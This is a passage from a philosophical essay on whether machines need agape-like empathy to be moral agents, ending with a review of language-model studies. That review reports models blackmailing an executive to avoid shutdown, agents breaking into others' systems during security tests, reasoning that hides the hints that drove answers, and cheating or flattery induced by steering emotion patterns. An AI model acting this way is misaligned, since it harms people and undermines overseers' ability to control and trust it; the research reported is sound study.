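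But DeBaets describes empathy mainly as a way of knowing about others. It lets a machine recognise that other people have their own thoughts and needs, and work out what might harm them. A robot could use sensors to detect stress in a person's voice or posture, and it would have to tell a toddler from a magazine rack before attempting a rescue. This is cognitive empathy, which a machine could have without feeling anything, and she says explicitly that consciousness isn't necessary.

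DeBaets also says that a moral agent has to give other beings moral weight and that emotion is necessary for machine morality, though she doesn't explain what an emotion would be in a machine that wasn't conscious. It might be something that directs the machine's attention to people in trouble and makes it treat their needs as urgent, as fear and pity do in us. The machine on the ward could have that too. On this reading, she requires a moral agent to have empathy but not to feel it, so her condition is compatible with the sufficiency claim, provided that sound moral reasoning includes knowing what other people need. Her fourth condition, which she thinks designers could build in, includes desiring the good.

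### Acting for reasons without being responsible

Even if the machine on the ward acts for moral reasons, it is a moral agent only if it can also be held responsible. Misselhorn says some machines could be moral agents in a "functional" sense, midway between Kant's shopkeeper, who treats customers honestly because it is good for business, and someone who acts from duty. Such a machine would do the right thing because it had processed the morally relevant facts and applied the right norm. She denies that it would be responsible, because it would lack consciousness, free will and genuine intentions.

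Misselhorn also thinks that a machine's functional agency depends on people to interpret what it does. Her example is a chatbot that recognises mental crises and offers help. If it kept running after every human had died, it would no longer be a moral agent, whereas the last human alive still would be. This seems right for a program whose messages mean something only to us. It is less obviously right for a robot that kept finding and treating injured animals, since the animals would recover whether or not anyone was there to interpret what the robot did.

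*Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* sets out a more traditional standard for responsibility, under which a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. The paper doesn't list consciousness as a condition, but it suggests that each of these conditions may presuppose it, as praise and punishment do.

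Semler answers that praise can have more than one purpose. Praising the robot to make it happy would be pointless, but if it helped a stranger because helping was right, it deserves credit whether or not it enjoys the praise. She also imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She can't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. The victim might see a reason, if an apology from something that can't feel sorry seems worthless to him.

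Semler concedes that her argument won't convince people who base responsibility on emotions, as Strawson's followers do. For them, the machine could at most be answerable for the dose it gave, because it could explain its decision and correct it. For philosophers who base responsibility on recognising reasons and acting on them, a machine that did both reliably would have a strong claim to be a moral agent. Formosa and colleagues say, more cautiously, that a future machine that learned from cases and checked its conclusions against moral principles might have limited moral agency, or might only appear to deliberate.

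## Whether such a machine could be as good as the best humans, 2010 to today

Suppose that the machine on the hospice ward is a moral agent after all. It recognises moral reasons, acts on them and can answer for what it does, but it still feels nothing. The equivalence claim implies that it falls short of the most moral humans all the same. As an argument, the claim goes like this:

1. The most moral humans have agape-like empathy, which contributes something to their moral goodness.
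2. A machine can equal them only if it has what this empathy contributes.
3. Only agape-like empathy could supply it.

Therefore a machine can equal the most moral humans only if it has agape-like empathy.

The first premise is doubtful. About half of the rescuers in the Oliners' study first helped because a group they belonged to expected it, and Zell Kravinsky gave away a kidney after working out the odds. If some of the best people lack agape-like empathy, a machine could equal those people without it. If the very best do have it, it might help them notice what matters, move them to act, give other people something worth having, or make them more admirable. In each case, we can ask whether sound reasoning and cognitive empathy would do as well.

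### Noticing what matters

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh drew on the idea that emotions are judgements about what matters to us. If that is right, a robot without emotions could follow rules but might miss the finer distinctions that morality requires. He therefore called such robots "psychopathic" and thought they would be dangerous.

*The heart of an AI*, a paper on machines and moral emotions, supports a similar view with a scene from the film *I, Robot*. Two cars have plunged into a river, with a policeman called Spooner in one and a 12-year-old girl in the other. In the paper's version, a robot saves Spooner because his chance of surviving is 30% and hers is 28%. (The film gives the robot a better excuse, with 45% against 11%.)

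The robot's mistake is that it considers only one fact, so it seems callous when it lets a child drown over two percentage points. The girl has most of her life ahead of her, and in the film Spooner is shouting at the robot to save her. A robot that took her age and his wishes into account might well choose her without needing to feel anything.

The paper also compares such a machine to a researcher who studies pigeons, which find their way partly by sensing the Earth's magnetic field. After watching them for years, she could predict their routes, but she couldn't navigate by the field as they do because she lacks the sense. Similarly, a machine might learn to recognise people's feelings without acquiring the moral sense that comes from sympathy. But the researcher could still get home with a compass, without ever knowing what the pigeons sense, and a machine might likewise find another way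 to act morally.

A machine would be guided by what people say, how they look and what usually happens next, and it could also ask them. The nurse has all of this and her own reactions. Suppose an old man gets agitated whenever someone straightens his blanket without a word. She realises that she would hate to be handled like an object, so she starts asking him first. A machine that had learned about illness from what patients say might miss the reason for his agitation if patients rarely mention it. But the nurse's reactions may mislead her about people who are very unlike her, and a machine that had learned from thousands of patients might understand them better.

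The question of whether a machine needs empathy also arises for Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who judges conduct partly by sympathising. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (Tomczak, 2023) considers using AI to supplement the spectator that people imagine. The AI could draw on far more varied circumstances than anyone meets in a lifetime, which might correct biases that people share with everyone around them. But if it had learned only from their own society, it might amplify those biases. Tomczak adds that following rules isn't enough, because true sympathy also requires understanding emotions.

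Understanding may be all the machine needs to advise people well. A deaf man can tune a piano with an electronic meter, though only because people who can hear have settled what counts as in tune. A machine would likewise depend on knowing what creatures with feelings enjoy and dread, but it wouldn't need feelings itself. Only tests of actual machines can show whether any of them knows people well enough.

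### Being moved to act

A nurse may notice that a man is frightened and do nothing. When she does help, it is often because she feels sorry for him. In a machine, a stable goal might prompt the same help. *Constructing an AI Moral Agent* (2025), a conference paper in religious studies, says that to act in a way that looks compassionate, a machine would have to recognise suffering, be disposed to relieve it, and do so competently without causing more. The paper argues that a machine that also had the right motivation would be a moral agent. It adds that such dispositions could be as stable as virtue ethics requires, because today's systems learn them in training and keep them afterwards.

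Even if training fixes a system's internal settings, the system can still treat a patient well when a request comes in one form and badly when it comes in another. The machine needs to behave consistently even in situations that its training didn't cover. If engineers achieved this, that consistency would be more dependable than human sympathy, which may weaken by the end of a double shift.

But sympathy can protect people against bad principles, which a goal might not do. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued for this role of sympathy in 1974, using the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slave-owning society, so he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner. He means to turn Jim in, but when the moment comes he can't do it. Bennett contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who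 thought his men had a duty to overcome any pity for the people they murdered.

By stipulation, the machine on the ward reasons from sound principles, so it doesn't need this protection. A real machine might need it, because its designers could get the principles wrong. Engineers could provide the protection without giving the machine feelings, by adding a separate process that stops it whenever its plan would leave someone screaming, whatever its principles imply. Such a process would be hard to make as broad as human sympathy, which responds to harms nobody thought to list. But sympathy is not very dependable. It didn't stop Himmler, and in Batson's experiment it led people to move Sheri Summers ahead of children who needed the treatment more.

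So there is a good case for giving a machine more than one safeguard, but a weaker case that one of them must be empathy.

### What the patient receives

Even if the machine notices everything the nurse would and acts just as well, her patient may get something from her that the machine can't give him. The best-known example comes from a 1976 paper by the American philosopher Michael Stocker, later published in French as *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines* (Stocker, 2008). You are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, and Smith crosses town to visit you again. You thank him for being such a good friend. He protests that he is only doing his duty, and you gradually realise that he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more.

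Stocker thinks Smith's visit is lacking, including in moral merit. Smith's motive has nothing essentially to do with you, so anyone else who needed cheering up as much would have served just as well.

Stocker doesn't think motives always matter this much. He says some morally important things, such as feeding the sick, can be done well from any motive. In another of his examples, you are a patient in a psychiatric hospital and ask when you can leave. The psychiatrist says "Very soon", but you learn that he tells patients whatever he thinks will be good for them to hear. After that, you can hardly have a real conversation with him. You want him to say what he really thinks, which takes honesty rather than tenderness. The machine on the ward tells a dying man the truth because he asked for it, so it can offer that honesty.

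Neither honesty nor agape would be enough in Smith's case, because you wanted friendship. If Smith had come out of heartfelt love for every human being, he would have been just as glad to visit the man in the next bed. Stocker himself says that someone who values you only as an example of love in general still fails to value you as a particular person. His example is therefore good evidence that particular love is valuable, but it does little to support the equivalence claim.

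Felt concern from a stranger is valuable too. A dying man with no visitors may be comforted to know that the nurse is sorry for him, even if she would be as sorry for anyone. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines machines that are competent moral agents but have no experiences. She argues that we should still sometimes care whether they or humans make a decision, and that this should affect which decisions we leave to machines. One reason is that humans feel emotions while these machines have at most a functional equivalent, a difference she calls the "affective asymmetry".

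Her Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), applies this to several cases. A mechanic must decide whether to move Mel up the queue because she needs to get home to a sick cat. Mel is owed a fair hearing, and a machine could give her one. A military commander must decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on a mission that might kill her. Here Semler prefers a human, because soldiers rely on a feeling of solidarity, and because a commander should feel the weight of the decision and have to live with it. Doctors fall in between. A machine might be fine for a single screening, but during long treatment a patient may want a doctor who feels how serious the situation is.

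Coeckelbergh suggested a way round the asymmetry. He thought robots might one day learn to appear to have emotions, and that this is less troubling than it sounds because human morality also relies on appearances. Nobody can look inside Smith to check how he feels. Semler replies that we trust the appearances in other humans because we know humans can feel, whereas we know her machines can't. She also imagines that Bert acts lovingly towards Ernie but doesn't care about him at all. Ernie would surely change his mind about the relationship if he found out. If the machine on the ward won't lie to a man about how long he has to live, it shouldn't fake grief at his bedside either, because that would also deceive him.

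People can still value a relationship with something they know doesn't feel. Semler quotes users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who say they love it. She accepts that their feelings are sincere and that the chatbot may do them good, but she compares the relationship to a fan's one-sided attachment to a celebrity. A patient might sometimes even prefer a machine. A proud man who has soiled his bed, for example, may be glad that the machine cleaning him up can't feel disgust or pity.

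Failing to give a patient felt concern doesn't automatically make the machine morally worse. A nurse who speaks no Portuguese can't comfort a frightened Portuguese patient in his own language, but she isn't morally worse than a nurse who can. Semler says she prefers humans for certain roles, but not because they make better moral decisions. Her argument supports keeping human nurses on the ward. It would support the equivalence claim only if the ability to feel concern were more like kindness than like speaking Portuguese.

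### Acting for the right reasons

Philosophers use "moral worth" for the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing. One influential family of accounts bases this credit on the agent's reasons. In the early 2000s Nomy Arpaly used Huck Finn to argue that people can deserve it even if they believe they are doing wrong. In her view, Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping Jim right. Julia Markovits defended a related account in 2010, in which an action has moral worth if the agent's reasons for doing it match the reasons that make it right.

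The machine does well by this standard. It raises the dose because the man is struggling to breathe and has chosen relief, and these facts make the higher dose right. If it did so only because the hospital's rules required it, it would deserve less credit, but so would a human. Arpaly adds that an agent deserves more credit the more deeply she cares. People who care deeply tend to notice more, persist longer and feel more. The machine could match the nurse in noticing and persisting but not in feeling.

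Other accounts make feeling part of being good. Aristotle said that nobody would call a man just if he took no pleasure in acting justly. The philosopher Roger Crisp reports that modern critics of duty think the dutiful agent isn't doing, or feeling, enough. For example, if the nurse heard in the morning that her patient had slept peacefully and that his daughter had arrived in time, and felt nothing, we would wonder whether she had ever cared about him.

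But this may be because gladness is normally a sign of caring in humans. People are usually pleased to get what they want, so someone who isn't pleased probably didn't want it much. We can't infer the same about a machine that couldn't be pleased by anything. Its concern for the man would have to show in other ways, such as what it gives up to help him and how hard it looks for alternatives when its first plan fails.

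Defenders of feeling can answer that gladness and sorrow are more than signs, because they are fitting responses to what happens to people. On this view, a man's suffering merits sorrow as well as relief. If so, the machine does nothing wrong, but it responds less fully to his value than the nurse does.

That is the best argument for the equivalence claim, because no improvement in the machine's reasoning would close the gap. But the argument depends on a view about the right response to suffering, and someone who thinks that helping is enough can reject it without getting any facts wrong.

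### Temptation and cost

The machine also has less to overcome than a human would. It doesn't want the morphine for itself or dread the smell of the ward, and it isn't missing its daughter's birthday. Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, considers the virtues an AI might have, including almost infinite patience. He thinks something is lost when patience meets no inner resistance, because human patience consists partly in overcoming the urge to rush.

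In the 1970s Philippa Foot distinguished two ways doing right can be hard. A poor man who finds a full wallet needs more honesty to return it than a rich man does, so returning it shows more virtue. But if someone finds it hard only because he is always tempted to steal, the struggle shows that he is less honest. On this view, the machine's freedom from temptation doesn't count against it. Kant had gone further, holding that a perfectly holy will would be better than a human will because it would have no temptations.

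A harder problem is that such a machine would have nothing of its own to lose. Semler assumes that only conscious beings have interests, so a machine without experiences has none to weigh against other people's good. She concludes that it would have to sacrifice itself to save a human from even a minor violation of rights, unless other people's interests were at stake. Such a machine could therefore hardly go beyond its duty. When Urmson's soldier throws himself on a grenade, he gives up a life that he was entitled to keep. A machine that did the same would only be doing what was required, and whoever had paid for it would bear the main loss.

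This affects how much gratitude or praise the machine deserves, but it is less clear that it makes the machine less good. Wolf's Loving Saint gives up his fishing trip without regret, and most people wouldn't admire him more if he had resented it. But unlike the machine, he has a life of his own to devote to others.

### Theologians on machines and love

Christian writers have made self-sacrifice central to the question. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Capable of Love through Self-Sacrifice?*, Pugeda and Aguas (2024) regard loving self-sacrifice as a human capacity that reflects our creation in God's image. They argue that an AI's self-sacrifice would only resemble agape, because the AI would probably either have been programmed to do it or not fully understand what it was doing.

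Neither alternative is decisive. Parents and churches teach people to make sacrifices, and we don't usually call the sacrifices fake for that reason. A machine might also understand correctly that shutting down would mean nothing for it. The real difficulty is that a machine without interests has nothing to sacrifice, and on Semler's assumption it would have to be conscious to have interests. But a being could have interests without empathy. A machine that could suffer and chose to suffer for others on principle would be making a sacrifice, even if it never felt sorry for anyone.

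The religious scholar Terryl Givens, writing in Wayfare, bases his argument on vulnerability. He accepts that engineers could program an AI to seek the greatest benefit for everyone in its care, but he thinks it could hardly be said to love them. In his view, loving people means letting what happens to them affect you. A parent whose child brings nothing but joy is still vulnerable, because the child might have suffered. Givens cites the apostle Paul's remark about giving everything away without love to argue that agape is more than conduct. He also rejects Bloom's preference for kindness over empathy, because kindness without shared suffering might make good policy but can't be the basis of a personal relationship.

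Givens makes a strong case that the machine doesn't love anyone in the ordinary sense. To reach the equivalence claim, he would also have to show that being among the most moral requires loving people this vulnerably. Many Christians would say that it does, because they take Jesus as the model of goodness. Peters (2019) argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love* that we learn how to live a godly life and be truly human from agape, not from rational intelligence. If he is right, a machine could surpass us in intelligence without coming closer to what matters most. Someone who doesn't share his theology would need another reason to rank love above steady justice.

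In January 2025, the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. According to *Constructing an AI Moral Agent*, the note argues that AI can't truly be a moral agent because its decisions aren't free. The note also says that AI can simulate empathy but can't experience it. The conference paper objects that such arguments exaggerate the gap between humans and machines, and that people should be able to protect human dignity and responsibility without relying on that gap. If the note is right about freedom, the question of whether a machine could equal the best humans doesn't arise, because the machine isn't a moral agent.

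### A machine with no favourites

The machine might also come closer to agape than people do, at least if agape means Outka's equal regard, which values everyone simply as a human being. It has none of the partiality that Hume found in human sympathy, because it has no relatives or countrymen and doesn't like one patient better than another. It could do as much for a stranger as for a patient it had looked after for months, whereas even the kidney donors were somewhat less generous to strangers than to people close to them.

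White's worry that loving everyone would leave no time for friends doesn't apply either, because the machine has no friends to neglect. It also doesn't tire, so it gives the same care to the man who spits at it and once beat his children as to the man in the next bed.

Dorobantu describes a similar possibility as "unbounded empathy", the ability to consider the emotional states of many individuals at once, perhaps of different species, which he says resembles God's compassion for all creation. He is imagining a conscious machine, but he still finds its empathy eerie and even deceitful if it has never felt anything like human hurt. He compares it to the film *Her*, in which a man discovers that the AI he loves is also having romances with many other users. The man's dismay is understandable in a romance, but a patient who learned that his nurse was equally kind to everyone else on the ward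 would have no reason to feel betrayed.

There are two better reasons for caution. First, treating everyone alike isn't enough for equal regard. A vending machine treats all its customers alike because it has no regard for any of them. The machine on the ward does better only if it really takes each person's good as a reason to act, as this argument has assumed. Second, a machine with no family ties could still be biased. If it learned from records in which doctors took some people's pain less seriously, it might do the same.

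People also want more than impartiality from those who judge them. Semler thinks a defendant should be judged by people who could one day be on trial themselves, and a machine that nobody can harm or wrong could never be on trial. She admits that machines might seem ideal as jurors, since irrelevant feelings wouldn't sway them.

### Which version of the claim survives

If agape-like empathy means a settled will to everyone's good, the equivalence claim may well be true, but it raises no special difficulty for the machine. The machine already has such a will, or something very like it, and might even have a steadier one than any human. Véliz would deny that a being without sentience can have such a will, but that is an objection to calling the machine a moral agent at all.

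If "agape-like empathy" means sharing everyone's feelings, the claim that a machine needs it to equal the best humans is false. No human can do that, so it can't be what makes the best humans good. Being ready to share the feelings of each person one meets doesn't seem necessary either, judging by how little personal distress the kidney donors reported.

The claim that artificial moral agents need agape-like empathy is worth defending if it refers to felt concern, a readiness to be sorry or glad for anyone, including people who are hard to like. A machine doesn't seem to need felt concern to decide as well as the best humans, provided that it understands people accurately enough. It might not need it to act as reliably either, though an engineer who wasn't sure of the machine's principles would have reason to want something that served the same function as sympathy. If equaling the best humans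 means being as admirable as they are, the claim could still be true, but only if feeling for people is part of responding to them well.

Anyone who takes that view must also rank Wolf's Rational Saint below the Loving Saint if he acts on principle without feeling for the people he helps, even though he works as hard and may give up more. Someone who thinks the two saints are equally good has no reason to rank the machine below them merely because it doesn't feel concern.

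## What language models show about moral reasoning and empathy, 2023 to today

In the hospice example, we assume that the machine reasons soundly. The closest real systems are large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them to predict text, using an enormous amount of human writing, and then train them to be helpful and avoid harm. Whether they feel anything is disputed, but researchers can test how they reason about moral problems and how caring they seem.

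### Moral advice

In 2025 the psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. On average, American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

Ordinary readers might miss subtle mistakes, though, and GPT-4o might have seen some of the columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used twenty dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4, the model they tested, came out. Their judges included academics and clergy with experience of ethics, as well as business students and members of the public, and none knew who had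 written which advice. When judges compared the two replies directly, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but only eleven experts made the comparison, so their result could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that people find the advice useful, but weaker evidence that the model reasons from sound principles, because the judges saw only the finished advice. Someone who had read thousands of advice columns could write a sensible reply without understanding why it was sensible.

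Good writing can also make reasoning look better than it is. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. According to The Psychologist, participants tended to find GPT-4's answers more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. But the human answers came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style.

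Another approach is to check whether models agree with people. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that an earlier model's ratings of 464 actions correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. But a correlation shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models' ratings again correlated highly with those of 940 people, yet differed clearly in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

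Even perfect agreement with people's moral judgments wouldn't show that a model reasons well, because those judgments can be wrong. A model that agreed with Huckleberry Finn's neighbours would have sent Jim, who had escaped slavery, back to his owner.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) therefore scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, and in others it has to act on its own, for example by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion describes one thing that good reasoning should include or avoid, and is weighted by importance. The researchers tested several language models as judges against human graders, then used one to check which criteria each model's written reasoning satisfied.

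The criteria in *MoReBench* don't seem to favour a particular verdict. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in thirty of the dilemmas, and the two sides scored about equally well. This makes the benchmark more relevant to the sufficiency claim than a test of whether a model gives the popular answer.

On average, fourteen models from 2025 satisfied these shares of the criteria:

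| What the reasoning should do | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Proceed clearly and systematically | 53.6% |
| Identify the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Help someone decide what to do | 50.1% |
| Weigh the considerations against one another | 47.9% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing one consideration against another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 26.9% of the criteria for weighing considerations. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, it did not consider that students who relied on a tutor might stop thinking for themselves and then do worse in tournaments.

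Scores on the benchmark were almost unrelated to scores on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. This matters for the scaling claim because it suggests that "capacity to reason" isn't a single quantity, at least in these models. A new model might be far better at mathematics but no better at moral reasoning, and it would be odd to hold it more responsible for a patient because of its mathematical ability.

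The low percentages don't show that the models reasoned worse than people. The criteria are demanding, and even the experts' strong arguments averaged about 0.54 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. Models also earn credit for writing down their steps. In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest, perhaps because it spelled out more of its reasoning. More capable models have come out since, so the figures are a poor guide to what the latest models can do.

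A separate set of 150 dilemmas comes closer to testing whether models can reason from principles, because each asked the model to reason within one moral theory. On average, models scored 65.9% for Kant's ethics, 64.8% for Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% for David Gauthier's theory, in which morality is a bargain between self-interested people. So the models could apply a principle they were given with moderate success. That is more flexible than the Kantian machine Powers imagined, which needed its maxims in a standard form, but it doesn't show that a model has principles of its own.

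In *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, two versions of ChatGPT rated arguments from each of Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. They generally preferred arguments from later stages. In a dilemma about workers who act against their company, for example, the newer version gave a stage 5 argument against the workers an average of 3.72, and a stage 1 argument against them 1.18. But recognising a sophisticated argument is easier than thinking of one, and easier still after reading many discussions of Kohlberg.

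### When the wording changes the answer

Someone who reasons from principles should give the same answer when only the wording of the question changes. Early versions of ChatGPT often gave different answers. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

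Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested newer models more systematically. In their first study, they compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set a person's own interests against the common good. When the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing.

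In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. For example, a model might say no when a nurse asks whether she should tell a doctor her patient's secret, and also say no when she asks whether she should keep it. If she has to do one or the other, one of these answers must be wrong. 404 Media reports that the wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

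Models' sensitivity to how a question is phrased is a problem for the view that they respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza required an agent to recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider could understand, and nobody could make sense of a nurse who kept or betrayed a secret depending on how you phrased the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could change when the researchers merely relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up. The same caution applies to any study that uses only one version of each question.

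Letting a model reason before it answers may help, but not always. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two models on the trolley problem 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley, which would kill one person instead of five, 41.5% of the time and advised against it 30.7% of the time. o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, recommended diverting it 99.2% of the time and never advised against it. But when saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge, o1-mini recommended pushing him 40.1% of the time, advised against it 19.4% of the time, and refused to answer about a third of the time.

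The models also fall short of agape's impartiality, although they have no relatives or countrymen to favour. In 50,400 trials, Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, and these attributes biased every model's choices. The preferences differed between models, so they are hard to attribute to a shared principle.

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and found that the biases probably came from this training. Companies use it partly to make models behave better, but it may have made the models' moral choices less coherent.

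None of this rules out moral agency. People are also more willing to accept harm from doing nothing than from acting, and change their minds when the wording changes. If moral agency required perfect consistency, hardly any adult would be a moral agent. But the sufficiency claim depends on sound reasoning, and a model that reverses its advice when only the wording changes isn't reasoning soundly in that case.

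### Whether models do what they say is right

In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and his colleagues gave GPT-4 and a version of Claude two questionnaires, one on abstract values, such as how much fairness matters, and one on particular wrongs. Each model's answers were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but its judgements of particular wrongs didn't match the values it had endorsed. The researchers compared this to hypocrisy, though neither questionnaire tested how the models behave.

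Experiments that let models act reveal more. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave sixteen models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and models from several other companies did so in most trials. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before choosing it.

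These models resemble the machine in the invented example, which always recognised the decisive reason but often didn't act on it. They also look like psychopathic people who know right from wrong but don't care. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, and a model might have treated it as fiction. Fiction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it described the situation as real in its reasoning than when it described it as a test. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail much less common but didn't eliminate it.

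Such conduct has also happened outside fictional companies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their instructions and broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

Training can change how a model acts as well as what it says. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on small sets of examples to behave like one of two imaginary agents from economics. One cares only about its own payoff. The other also cares about what would happen if everyone did as it does, an idea that comes from Kant. Economists often write this agent's utility as

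u = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if everyone did the same

where κ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight it gives to the second consideration.

For example, suppose two fishermen share a lake. Each earns 3 if both limit their catch and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, he earns 5. When the other man limits his catch, a fisherman with a κ of 0 will overfish, because 5 is more than 3. If his κ is 0.75, overfishing is worth only 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 to him, so he limits his catch too.

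Training made the models behave more like whichever agent the researchers had chosen. So researchers may be able to train a machine to follow something like Kant's test without giving it feelings. But a similar set of examples could make it selfish instead, which supports Hew's view that the people who supply a machine's rules are responsible for what it does.

A model's account of its own reasons isn't always accurate either. In another 2025 study from Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using the hint about a quarter of the time. This is a problem for answerability, because a family that asked why a machine had raised a man's dose would learn little from an explanation that left out the actual cause.

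People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, often without knowing it. But engineers can examine the inside of a model and might eventually be able to check its explanations.

### Replies that sound caring

Language models can be very good at sounding empathetic. A review by Alastair Howcroft and colleagues, published in the British Medical Bulletin in October 2025, found fifteen studies that compared how chatbots and health professionals replied to patients. The chatbots' replies received significantly higher empathy ratings in thirteen of the studies, and the two exceptions were both about dermatology. Across the studies with enough data to pool, the chatbots' average advantage was about two points on a ten-point scale.

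These were ratings of written replies, and the raters mostly weren't the patients. A doctor answering messages between appointments may write two sentences, whereas a chatbot can write four sympathetic paragraphs in a few seconds. The studies don't show that a chatbot would comfort a frightened patient better than a nurse at the bedside.

More importantly, the studies measured perceived empathy, meaning how empathetic a reply seems to its reader. A reply can seem empathetic because its writer understood the patient, felt for him, or used the phrases that such people use. A high rating is some evidence of cognitive empathy if the reply picks out exactly what the patient is worried about. It isn't evidence of affective empathy or empathic concern, because a writer who felt nothing for the patient could get the same rating.

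Experiments show that people value a message less when they believe an AI wrote it. In 2024 Yidan Yin and colleagues found that AI-generated messages made people feel more heard than human-written messages did, but that people felt less heard if they thought a message came from an AI. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine experiments in which more than 6,000 participants received AI-written replies. Participants who believed a person had written their reply found it more empathetic and supportive. Some chose to wait for a human's reply rather than get an AI's immediately.

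The source seems to matter less for advice than for sympathy, since good advice is useful whoever gives it, while people who want sympathy partly want someone to feel it. Meincke and colleagues gave 642 people dilemmas from the newspaper column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% wanted it to come from a human expert. Among those who saw both pieces of advice with their sources, 53.2% preferred the human's, and when the sources were hidden, 46.3% did. So people doubt a machine's advice much less once they have read it.

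In *The compassion illusion*, an opinion paper, Ajeesh and Joseph (2025) argue that machines can imitate the expression of empathy but not the experience of it. They worry that people used to tireless reassurance from machines will come to expect less empathy from one another, and that real people, who are fallible and have emotional limits, will start to seem inadequate. They recommend that systems disclose that their empathy is simulated and sometimes encourage users to talk to a friend or counsellor. Disclosure would at least avoid the deception that makes fake grief at a man's bedside wrong.

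Ajeesh and Joseph treat it as settled that the systems feel nothing, because they work by matching cues with responses. But a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention sorrow either, though people feel it. Their conclusion may well be right, but they would need a theory of consciousness to establish it.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers have begun to study models' internal activity as well as their replies. In April 2026 a team at Anthropic published a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. The team had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as fear or calm, recorded its internal activity, and identified a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

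They then looked for these patterns elsewhere. In one test, a user told the model he had taken a common painkiller. As the researchers raised the stated dose to a dangerous level, the pattern for fear grew stronger and the one for calm grew weaker. Only the number changed, so the model wasn't just reacting to frightening words.

The patterns also affected what the model did. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to blackmail someone in a test like the one with the executive and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly. Strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. Strengthening the one for love made the model more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear, as pity might tempt a nurse to do.

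The researchers called these patterns "functional emotions" because they have some of the effects that emotions have in people. Fear, for example, makes a nurse check a dose again, and it also feels unpleasant. The experiments are evidence that the patterns affect the model's behavior in a similar way, but they don't show that the model feels anything, and the researchers didn't claim that it does.

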